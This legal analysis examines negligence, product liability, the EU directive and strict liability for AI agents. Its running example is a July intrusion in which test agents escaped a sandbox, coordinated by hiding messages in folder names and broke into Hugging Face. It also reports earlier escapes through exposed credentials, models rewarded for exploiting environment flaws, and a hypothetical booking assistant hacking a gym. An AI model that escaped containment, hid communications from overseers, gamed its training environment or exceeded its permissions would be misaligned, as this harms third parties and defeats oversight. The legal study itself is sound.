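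Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Judges rarely ask juries to do this calculation, and estimates of P for a new model may be off by more than a factor of ten. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter. A precaution that would be excessive for an agent that can only send emails may be necessary for one that can break into a bank, because L is much larger.

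Companies often defend themselves by pointing to what the rest of their industry does. This defense is harder to make in software than in most industries. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because their standard of care is hard to define. OpenAI nonetheless made a similar argument when California's attorney general sued it over the July intrusion. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

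The usual answer to this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. For custom to help its defence, OpenAI would have to show that other labs took the same precautions, not just that they had the same problem.

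### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Negligence law does not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly what happened. This is an objection to Rachum-Twaig (2020), which doubts that negligence law can deal with robots whose actions are "almost inherently unforeseeable". In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child being burned by a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

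Whether a court finds negligence can depend on how broadly it describes the harm. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack by hiding messages in folder names, as they did in July. It was much easier to predict that an agent being tested for hacking ability might hack somebody. The broader description seems right here, because the same precautions, a secure sandbox and someone watching it, would guard against both.

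Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) raises the harder problem of operators who can't tell when an AI system is wrong. Suppose doctors use one to read scans. They know it makes mistakes, but they don't know which scans it has misread, and checking every scan would defeat the purpose of using it. If they can't do anything differently in a particular case, it is hard to call them careless, and a patient harmed by a misread scan may go without compensation. Selbst also worries that people are bad at supervising machines, that AI brings new security weaknesses, and that its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others.

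Selbst's objection is less serious for agents that break the law, because operators can often limit what an agent does without predicting when it will go wrong. A spending cap would have protected Sebastian Heyneman from the Davos sponsorship regardless of why the agent agreed to it. The objection still applies when the agent needs the same permission to do its lawful work as to break the law.

### Judging the company or the machine

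In negligence cases, courts normally examine what people did, but a claimant might ask a court to judge the machine's conduct instead. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in 2018, a motorcyclist sued over a collision with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that had begun to change lanes and then moved back. The complaint, as quoted by his law firm, Lemberg Law, alleged that GM owed Nilsson a duty to have its car obey traffic laws, and that the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it hit him. It did not identify a mistake by GM's engineers. GM replied that the police had blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was unsafe. The parties settled, so no court decided whether to judge the car's conduct or the company's.

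Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, thinks that suppliers are probably strictly liable for harm their machines cause, while people who cause the same harm are liable only if they were careless. This discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Abbott therefore proposes that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should hold the supplier liable only if the machine's act was careless.

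Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people against them too. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if they had done their best. Abbott accepts that this would make people almost strictly liable for accidents, but points out that the law already treats clumsy and slow people this way. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a defendant of below-average intelligence.

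Ramakrishnan's objection that a general-purpose agent often has no sensible human counterpart also applies to Abbott's proposal. The comparison is easier when the agent breaks the law. A reasonable security tester would not break into a stranger's servers to get the answers to a test, so the July agents would fail a human standard. But OpenAI would then be liable even if its precautions had been excellent, much as it would be under vicarious liability. A court that wants to reward precautions therefore has to judge the company's conduct rather than the agent's.

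### When breaking a statute counts as carelessness

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a claimant can prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligent in itself. The doctrine generally applies only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. The defendant may also have an excuse. In California, for example, it can try to show that it acted as a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have.

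This doctrine applies to an agent's violation only if the defendant has also broken the law. That condition is easiest to meet when the statute puts the duty on the company and does not require intent. The main US hacking statute requires intentional access, so if nobody at OpenAI intended the access, there may be no violation to base the claim on. Victims face the same problem if they sue under the statute itself, because its provision for private lawsuits also requires a violation.

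A claimant might instead rely on a law about how companies run their tests. A developer that failed to follow the safety plan it published under California's SB 53 would itself have broken the law. But Hugging Face would have to show that SB 53 was meant to protect companies like it from intrusions like the one in July. That would be difficult, because the law's definition of a critical incident did not cover that intrusion.

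### Proving fault without seeing inside the model

Even a model's developer often can't explain why the model took a particular action. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) disagreed with the tentative consensus at the time that complex robots would be a formidable challenge for negligence law. Abraham and Sharkey also disagree, arguing in *Untangling AI Liability* that this "black box" is less of an obstacle than it looks because negligence is an objective standard. The court asks whether the defendant behaved reasonably, which does not depend on how the AI reached its decision.

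Judging the machine's conduct also means a court doesn't have to examine how the AI works. InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* reports Abbott's view that a court should ask whether a driverless car ran a red light without a good reason, not what went on inside the AI. Anat Lior told Axios that a court could reasonably infer fault just from the fact that the car ran the light.

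These replies work better for breach than for causation. If the gym says the booking assistant should have asked a human before changing other people's reservations, nobody needs to look inside the model to see that this would have helped. But if the gym says the developer should have trained the model differently, it must show that different training would probably have prevented the break-in. The developer may be able to test this by retraining the model, but the gym can't.

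### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis for AI developers' liability, partly because it covers so many situations. Many other scholars would replace it with stricter rules. Negligence can apply when a developer guards a dangerous model badly and someone steals it, or when a developer loses control of an agent in a test before any customer has used it. Product liability may not cover these cases, because it usually requires a sale or other commercial distribution.

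Under negligence, a court can also consider benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model helps strangers fix security flaws, but some users misuse it to attack computers. A developer held strictly liable for every attack, while earning little from the improved security, might withhold the model even if it would do far more good than harm.

However, Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law currently gives no remedy for some serious harms, including emotional distress, wrongful detention and purely financial loss, except in special circumstances. Suppose a shop's "detention bot", which locks the doors when it suspects a shoplifter, traps an innocent customer because the developer tested it carelessly. The customer usually has no negligence claim, because the law protects people from false imprisonment only when it is intentional. Ramakrishnan compares an agent that defrauds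 someone to an escaped parrot whose chatter about share prices misleads an investor. The parrot's owner is not liable to the investor, and existing law has no good way to treat the agent's developer differently.

Under the proposed solution, developers would have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless. The duty would be limited to agents because a general duty not to enable fraud would be too broad. It might, for example, expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil used what they had learned to defraud somebody.

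Ramakrishnan gives several arguments for this duty. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less because of those promises. Courts have also created new wrongs before, such as invasion of privacy, when the law lagged behind what most people thought was wrong. The best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A developer is even more closely connected to its agent, because it made the agent. The argument from promises is weaker, since most victims will never have heard of the promises, let alone relied on them.

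For a break-in, Ramakrishnan would have courts take the content of the duty from the hacking statute. Nobody at the company would need to have intended the access, but the court would have to decide what a person in the agent's place would have known. Some of Anthropic's prompts had said that the environment was simulated. A person who believed this might have committed no crime, even if somebody had very carelessly left the environment connected to the internet. A duty that depends on the agent's "crime" might not cover that carelessness.

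Ramakrishnan also worries about the cost of proving breach. Even if an agent has behaved outrageously, the victim may need months of document searches and expensive experts to show what the developer did wrong. That reduces what the victim can expect from a settlement and may deter them from suing. Suitable experts may also be hard to find, because many used to work for the leading labs and may still own shares in them, and others depend on the labs for access to their models.

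The existing doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") helps claimants who can't show exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man walking past. The court let him rely on the accident as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. One American version of the doctrine depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Another depends on whether such accidents ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

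Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI, modelled on the malfunction doctrine in product liability. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. Malfunctions could include acts that would be serious crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them, and acts that violated a clear safety expectation of users or other people. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

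It is less clear that a break-in by an agent usually means somebody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless labs, and the careless labs' agents commit twice as many break-ins. Those agents would then commit two thirds of all break-ins, but half of those would have happened even with proper care, so carelessness would have caused only a third of the total. The malfunction rule would help a victim prove breach, but it should not also relieve them of proving causation.

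The better argument for the rule is that the developer has the evidence, while an outsider may not know which precautions to ask about. Ramakrishnan does not think these changes would be enough and calls for regulation before release, partly because the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

### The July intrusion as a negligence claim

Switching off safeguards for a test is not careless in itself, since OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do without them, but it made other precautions more important. After the incident, OpenAI found that running the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If leaving these out raised the probability of a break-in by a similar factor, the Hand formula would justify far more spending on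 containment. OpenAI could also have watched for escapes without distorting the scores, because the test measured how well the models hacked targets inside the sandbox.

The earlier warnings make the break-in look foreseeable. On 26 May, during unrelated research, agents used Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed online to set up a route to the internet through Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. It is unclear how much its staff knew at the time, but a court could also ask what they would have learned from reasonable checks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that some models were rewarded in training after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can reinforce the behaviour.

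OpenAI's best defence is that it had closed the earlier escape route before the tests resumed, and that the agents then found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Nobody could have been expected to predict that particular flaw. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it should have anticipated that they might find one in the sandbox.

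Causation looks fairly easy to prove, because the intrusion would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests paused after 5 July. Better monitoring might also have prevented it. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, monitoring was an available precaution that OpenAI had not used where it was needed. However, the current system may be better than anything available in July, and American courts generally don't let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness.

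Loss is harder to prove. Ramakrishnan describes a model that keeps entering someone's database without damaging it. The owner has to spend heavily on investigation and protection, but existing tort law doesn't compensate them for this. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired their operation. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because the agents took control of some of its machines, which it had to rebuild. OpenAI could still argue that the cost of investigating everything else was only financial loss, and could ask the court to reduce any damages because of Hugging Face's own security flaws.

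Other victims may have less to claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to the state, agents in other incidents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If an agent has read a person's address but nobody has misused it, that person may have no loss that a court will compensate.

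The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations would suit a negligence claim, but the complaint alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices instead. The attorney general can therefore seek orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, and penalties of $2,500 per violation of the unfair-competition law, without proving anyone's losses from the break-in.

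## Testing for a defective product

A victim who can't prove that a company was careless may be able to prove that it sold a defective product. Lawyers usually describe product liability as strict, because it originally made manufacturers pay even if they had taken every precaution. Courts have since brought fault back into much of it, including the parts plaintiffs are most likely to use against AI developers.

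### From exploding bottles to reasonable designs

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was putting it in a restaurant's refrigerator. California's Supreme Court upheld her award by inferring that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought carelessness shouldn't matter. He argued that the manufacturer was in the best position to prevent defects and could spread the cost of injuries through its prices, while an injured person could rarely refute the manufacturer's evidence about its own factory.

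Traynor's view became law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit William Greenman on the forehead. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held the manufacturer strictly liable for selling a defective tool that injured someone. Two years later the American Law Institute published section 402A of its second *Restatement of Torts*, which most states adopted. The section made commercial sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they had "exercised all possible care".

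The rule works well for a bottle that explodes, because a court can compare it with the bottles that didn't. It works less well when the complaint is about the design, which every bottle shares. Any knife can cut its owner, so courts needed a way to tell a defective design from a useful product that carries some danger. Many began asking whether the manufacturer could have made the product safer at a reasonable cost. The Institute's third *Restatement*, published in 1998, adopted this risk-utility test. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, although the court judges the product rather than the company's conduct.

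| Claim | What the claimant must show | Whether it is strict in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This item departed from its intended design | Yes |
| Design defect, consumer-expectation test | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Largely, since the claimant need not show that a safer design was available |
| Design defect, risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | No, it is close to negligence |
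| Warning defect | The maker failed to give a reasonable warning | No, it is close to negligence |
| Malfunction doctrine | The product failed in a way that usually indicates a defect, and other causes are unlikely | Largely, since the claimant need not identify the defect or any carelessness |

Even under the risk-utility test, a shop can be strictly liable for a bad design it had no part in. Many states now protect innocent sellers from this liability.

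### Which test fits an agent that breaks the law

Suppose again that a booking assistant breaks into a gym's system to get a customer into a full class. A manufacturing-defect claim would hold the developer to the strictest rule, but it doesn't fit, because every customer gets the same model and nothing went wrong with this copy in particular. The gym could reply that the developer never intended any copy to break into computers. But hardly any manufacturer intends its design flaws, so accepting that argument would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect.

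The risk-utility test suits the gym if the fix is simple. The gym could propose a version of the assistant that asks a human before changing anyone else's reservation, and a jury could easily see that this would have helped. If the fix is to train the model differently, the gym will need an expert to show that the new model would have been safer without becoming much worse at booking classes. This is easier in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

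The consumer-expectation test best fits this kind of violation. Nobody who asks an assistant to book a spin class expects it to hack the gym's computers. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases in which jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a booking assistant shouldn't commit crimes, even though they may not know how a car's frame should behave in a collision. The test's weakness is that if agents break into systems often enough, consumers will come to expect it, and the developers with the worst records will have helped lower the standard.

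The malfunction doctrine would help a gym that knows nothing about the model. In *Cassisi v. Maytag* (1981), a Florida appeals court let a family whose home had burned down rely on an inference that their clothes dryer was defective, although they couldn't identify the fault. An assistant that hacks a gym when asked to book a spin class has malfunctioned in much the same way. But the claimant also has to show that other causes are unlikely. The developer will blame the booking company's instructions and permissions, and the gym would need the logs to rebut that.

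A warning defect fits this case worst. A notice that the assistant sometimes breaks into computers might deter customers, but the gym would never see it. The gym would therefore have to argue that a proper warning would have led the booking company to restrict the assistant.

### Whether an agent is a product

These tests apply only to products, which the third *Restatement* defines mainly as tangible property. The *Restatement* also counts other things, such as electricity, as products if people distribute and use them in a similar way. American courts have not settled whether software qualifies. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's driver app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him. In 2023 a California court thought Facebook was more like a service.

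The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge declined at that stage to treat the output as speech, and held that the app was a product for the claims about its design. Garcia could therefore complain about the app's lack of age checks or its characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not about the ideas in the conversations.

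The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that it had supplied the underlying model and helped build it into the app. The gym might use the same theory against a developer whose model runs inside another company's assistant.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they developed for social media, which is to look at how software functions and how its makers designed it. But Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. The court assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

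The distinction between design and ideas should cause less trouble for agents than for chatbots. When an assistant deletes a reservation, the gym's complaint has nothing to do with what the assistant expressed. The distinction is harder to draw if an agent does harm with words, for example by sending fraudulent emails. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the basic question of whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products.

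### Agents that nobody has sold

OpenAI's agents were not on sale when they broke into Hugging Face, and product liability generally applies only to companies that sell products or distribute them commercially. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a house, the homeowner can sue for negligence but can't easily claim that the carmaker sold a defective car. Hugging Face is in the same position. It might have a better product claim against the company whose flawed software let the agents out of the sandbox, which is odd because that company wasn't running the test.

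A stolen model raises the same problem, because the developer never chose to distribute it. The law is less clear about models released for free. The third *Restatement* covers companies that give products away to promote their business, which would include a developer that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services. It probably wouldn't include a university laboratory that publishes a model for other researchers. Even a commercial developer could object that strangers had changed the model since its release, because section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change.

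A claim can also fail because of the kind of loss. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), Traynor himself limited strict liability to physical injury and damage to property, leaving lost profits to contract law. A product claim is therefore possible if an agent crashes a car into a shop, but usually not if it signs its user up for an expensive sponsorship. It is uncertain whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

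### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest verdict so far over a product that shared control with its user came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert.

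Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the design and warning claims go to a jury in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Florida accepts both the consumer-expectation test and the risk-utility test. The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot made drivers complacent, monitored them too little, and worked on roads that Tesla's own manual listed as unsuitable. They pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which drivers could use only where it was designed to work. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often regained access by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again.

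Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers to watch the road, because everyone knows they should. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, which might not be obvious given its name and what Tesla's leaders had said about it. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention injury or death, so they were instructions and not warnings. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee hadn't read it. That would normally defeat the claim, but an expert said the manual was hard to reach on the touchscreen. Under the same distinction between instructions and warnings, a line under a chat window telling users to check the agent's work may not count as a warning that the agent might commit a crime.

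The manufacturing claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They asked Bloom to wait, arguing that experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software. She called the argument "specious" and applied the usual rule that a manufacturing defect must be something wrong with a particular item.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so although lawyers would call this a strict liability case, more than four fifths of the roughly $243 million depended on serious fault.

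Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the verdict stands, they want punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

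Business groups also back Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that features such as automatic braking for hazards outside the lane have drawbacks, because a car that brakes for a hazard that isn't there may be hit from behind. They also warn that manufacturers will leave out new safety technology if including some of it exposes them to liability for not including more. The point about braking is good, but the argument that the proposed features were not industry custom is less convincing, because Florida law judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the plaintiffs are right about Super Cruise, it was already possible to restrict where drivers could use such a system.

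If the verdict is upheld, it will be most useful in cases about agents that share control with a person. For example, an agent might ask its user to approve so many steps that the user stops reading the requests. A court could blame the user for approving a break-in and still find that the agent's design contributed to the mistake.

### Whether agents resemble ordinary products

Some scholars think product liability needs only small changes to deal with agents. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it can usually reduce the risk most cheaply and pass on the cost through its prices. Herbosch would hold users liable when they knowingly take a risk, like a doctor who treats a patient solely on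 the basis of a chatbot's analysis, and would have society bear some of the risk of AI that mostly benefits people other than its makers and users.

Herbosch's main proposal is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Courts usually treat the resulting errors as design defects, so claimants have to show that the product could reasonably have been safer. Under the proposal, a developer whose bad data caused harm would be strictly liable.

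To deal with uncertain causation, Herbosch borrows an approach from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages for a patient's lost chance of recovery. Suppose half of the break-ins by careless developers' agents would have happened even with proper care. A victim with a $500,000 loss can't show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, so the victim receives nothing under the ordinary rule. Under the lost-chance approach, the victim would receive $250,000.

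Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), describes the opposing view, that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, for instance, has argued that some AI systems need their own legal regime, and Alicia Lai has proposed legal personhood. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence is a more practical challenge, since product liability doesn't easily apply to a model that nobody has sold.

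A court can identify a badly made bottle by comparing it with the design, but a dataset has no similar blueprint. Under the proposal about training data, the court would therefore have to ask whether the data was good enough, which brings back the question of reasonableness that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The defect may also lie outside the data. Some of OpenAI's models were rewarded in training for exploiting flaws in their environment, which is a problem with the goals they were trained on.

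Herbosch also covers only "weak" AI that performs specific, targeted tasks. That description doesn't fit general-purpose agents that coordinated an attack on a company none of them had been told to enter. But Herbosch accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary, and that courts may eventually have to pay more attention to the agent's own behaviour.

### The new European rules

Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to go on learning after its release. The directive doesn't use the American distinction between design and manufacturing defects, and the claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date that was corrected from 9 December,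 according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The old rules still govern earlier products.

Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, as the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explain. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer, according to the European Parliament. An importer may be liable for a product made outside the EU, so a victim in the EU might not have to pursue a developer abroad.

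Suppose a newly released assistant breaks into a stranger's online storage and deletes her family photographs. Under the directive, she must still prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the assistant did not meet mandatory safety requirements or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if such a defect typically causes that kind of loss.

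In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and would otherwise face excessive difficulty proving it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission to explain how the presumptions should work, because the group fears that countries will apply them differently.

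The developer has a state-of-the-art defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence. The developer's own ignorance is not enough, so the defence will be hard to use for break-ins now that several laboratories have reported them. It also doesn't cover a defect that the developer knows about but can't fix.

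Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. The woman with the photographs has a claim, but the gym doesn't, and neither does the customer who lost a place in the class, because that loss is purely financial. Someone whose address an agent has read can't claim for the loss of privacy alone. A developer also isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive wouldn't cover an intrusion during an internal test, even if the victim were a person.

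Victims the directive does not cover can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them. According to the Council of the European Union (2024), the proposal would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Both individuals and businesses could have used it. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did.

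The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Opponents of the proposal had argued that the new product rules made it unnecessary. That argument is weakest for companies, which can't use those rules. If an agent damages a Lisbon gym's system, the gym will have to prove fault under Portuguese law, without the help that the directive gives the owner of the photographs.

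## Imposing civil liability without fault

A gym that can't prove carelessness or a defect could still recover its losses if the law made the developer pay simply because its agent caused the damage. Courts already impose this kind of liability on people who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite, and some scholars want to extend it to companies that build or run powerful AI. The gym would still have to show that the agent caused its loss, but the developer's precautions would be no defence.

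### Reservoirs, tigers and dynamite

The usual starting point is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable. It ruled that someone who makes an unusual use of land by keeping something there that is likely to do harm if it escapes does so at their own risk.

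Anthropic's three break-ins resemble the facts of Rylands v Fletcher, since an outside firm supplied a test environment that should have been closed and wasn't. However, English courts have largely confined the rule from that case to disputes between neighbouring landowners, and Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994.

The keeper of a tiger is liable if it bites someone, no matter how good the cage was. A dog's owner is traditionally strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that that particular dog was unusually dangerous. A developer whose agents have already broken into strangers' computers is at least in the position of an owner whose dog has bitten before.

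In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite and damaged a garage 125 feet away. The owner did not try to prove carelessness. New York's highest court held the contractors liable anyway, because the issue was who should pay for the damage, not whether they should have been blasting.

### Whether releasing an agent is abnormally dangerous

American courts ask whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". Most use the six factors in section 520 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, according to Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). A court need not find all six, but one is not normally enough. The table applies the factors to the release of a general-purpose agent that can break into computers.

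| Factor | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | A break-in is very unlikely in any single run, but a popular agent makes an enormous number of runs. |
| The likelihood that the harm will be great | This depends on the target. A break-in at a gym is a nuisance, while one at a power company could kill people. |
| Inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care | This favours strict liability if agents break in despite the best available safeguards, but not if ordinary monitoring would have stopped them. |
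| The extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Few companies can build such agents, but a great many people use them. |
| Inappropriateness of the activity to its location | Physical location hardly matters. A route to the internet does. |
| The extent to which the danger outweighs the value to the community | This probably counts against strict liability for a useful agent. |

Courts usually start by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway company that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million cleaning it up. The company wanted the chemical's manufacturer to pay without proof of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused, because carelessness had probably caused the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness.

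The July intrusion is a poor case for strict liability because Hugging Face has a fairly good argument that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by keeping the tests paused or monitoring them better. The stronger that argument is, the less reason a court has to abandon the negligence standard.

Section 20 of the third *Restatement* sets a stricter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. "Physical harm" means bodily injury or damage to tangible property, so stolen credentials and the cost of forensic specialists don't count.

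The requirement that an activity not be in common usage could also defeat many claims. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company does it, because the wires run to most buildings. A developer could argue that its agents are just as widespread. That argument would be weak if applied to OpenAI's July tests, since few organisations run hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off.

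Henson applies the six factors to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the software chose too few of them. Henson finds that three factors favour strict liability: the degree of risk, the severity of the harm, and the inability to remove the risk by taking care. The last finding is doubtful, because the manufacturer and outside researchers later removed 84% of the measured bias by changing what the software predicted.

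For AI, Henson would drop the factors about common usage and location and ask instead whether the harm was impossible to foresee even with reasonable care. If it was, a court could impose strict liability without considering anything else. This conflicts with section 20, which requires a foreseeable risk. The test would also produce an odd result for the July incident. OpenAI had several warnings, so the harm was arguably foreseeable and the test would point towards negligence, while a company that had received no warning would be more likely to face strict liability.

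### The case for strict liability

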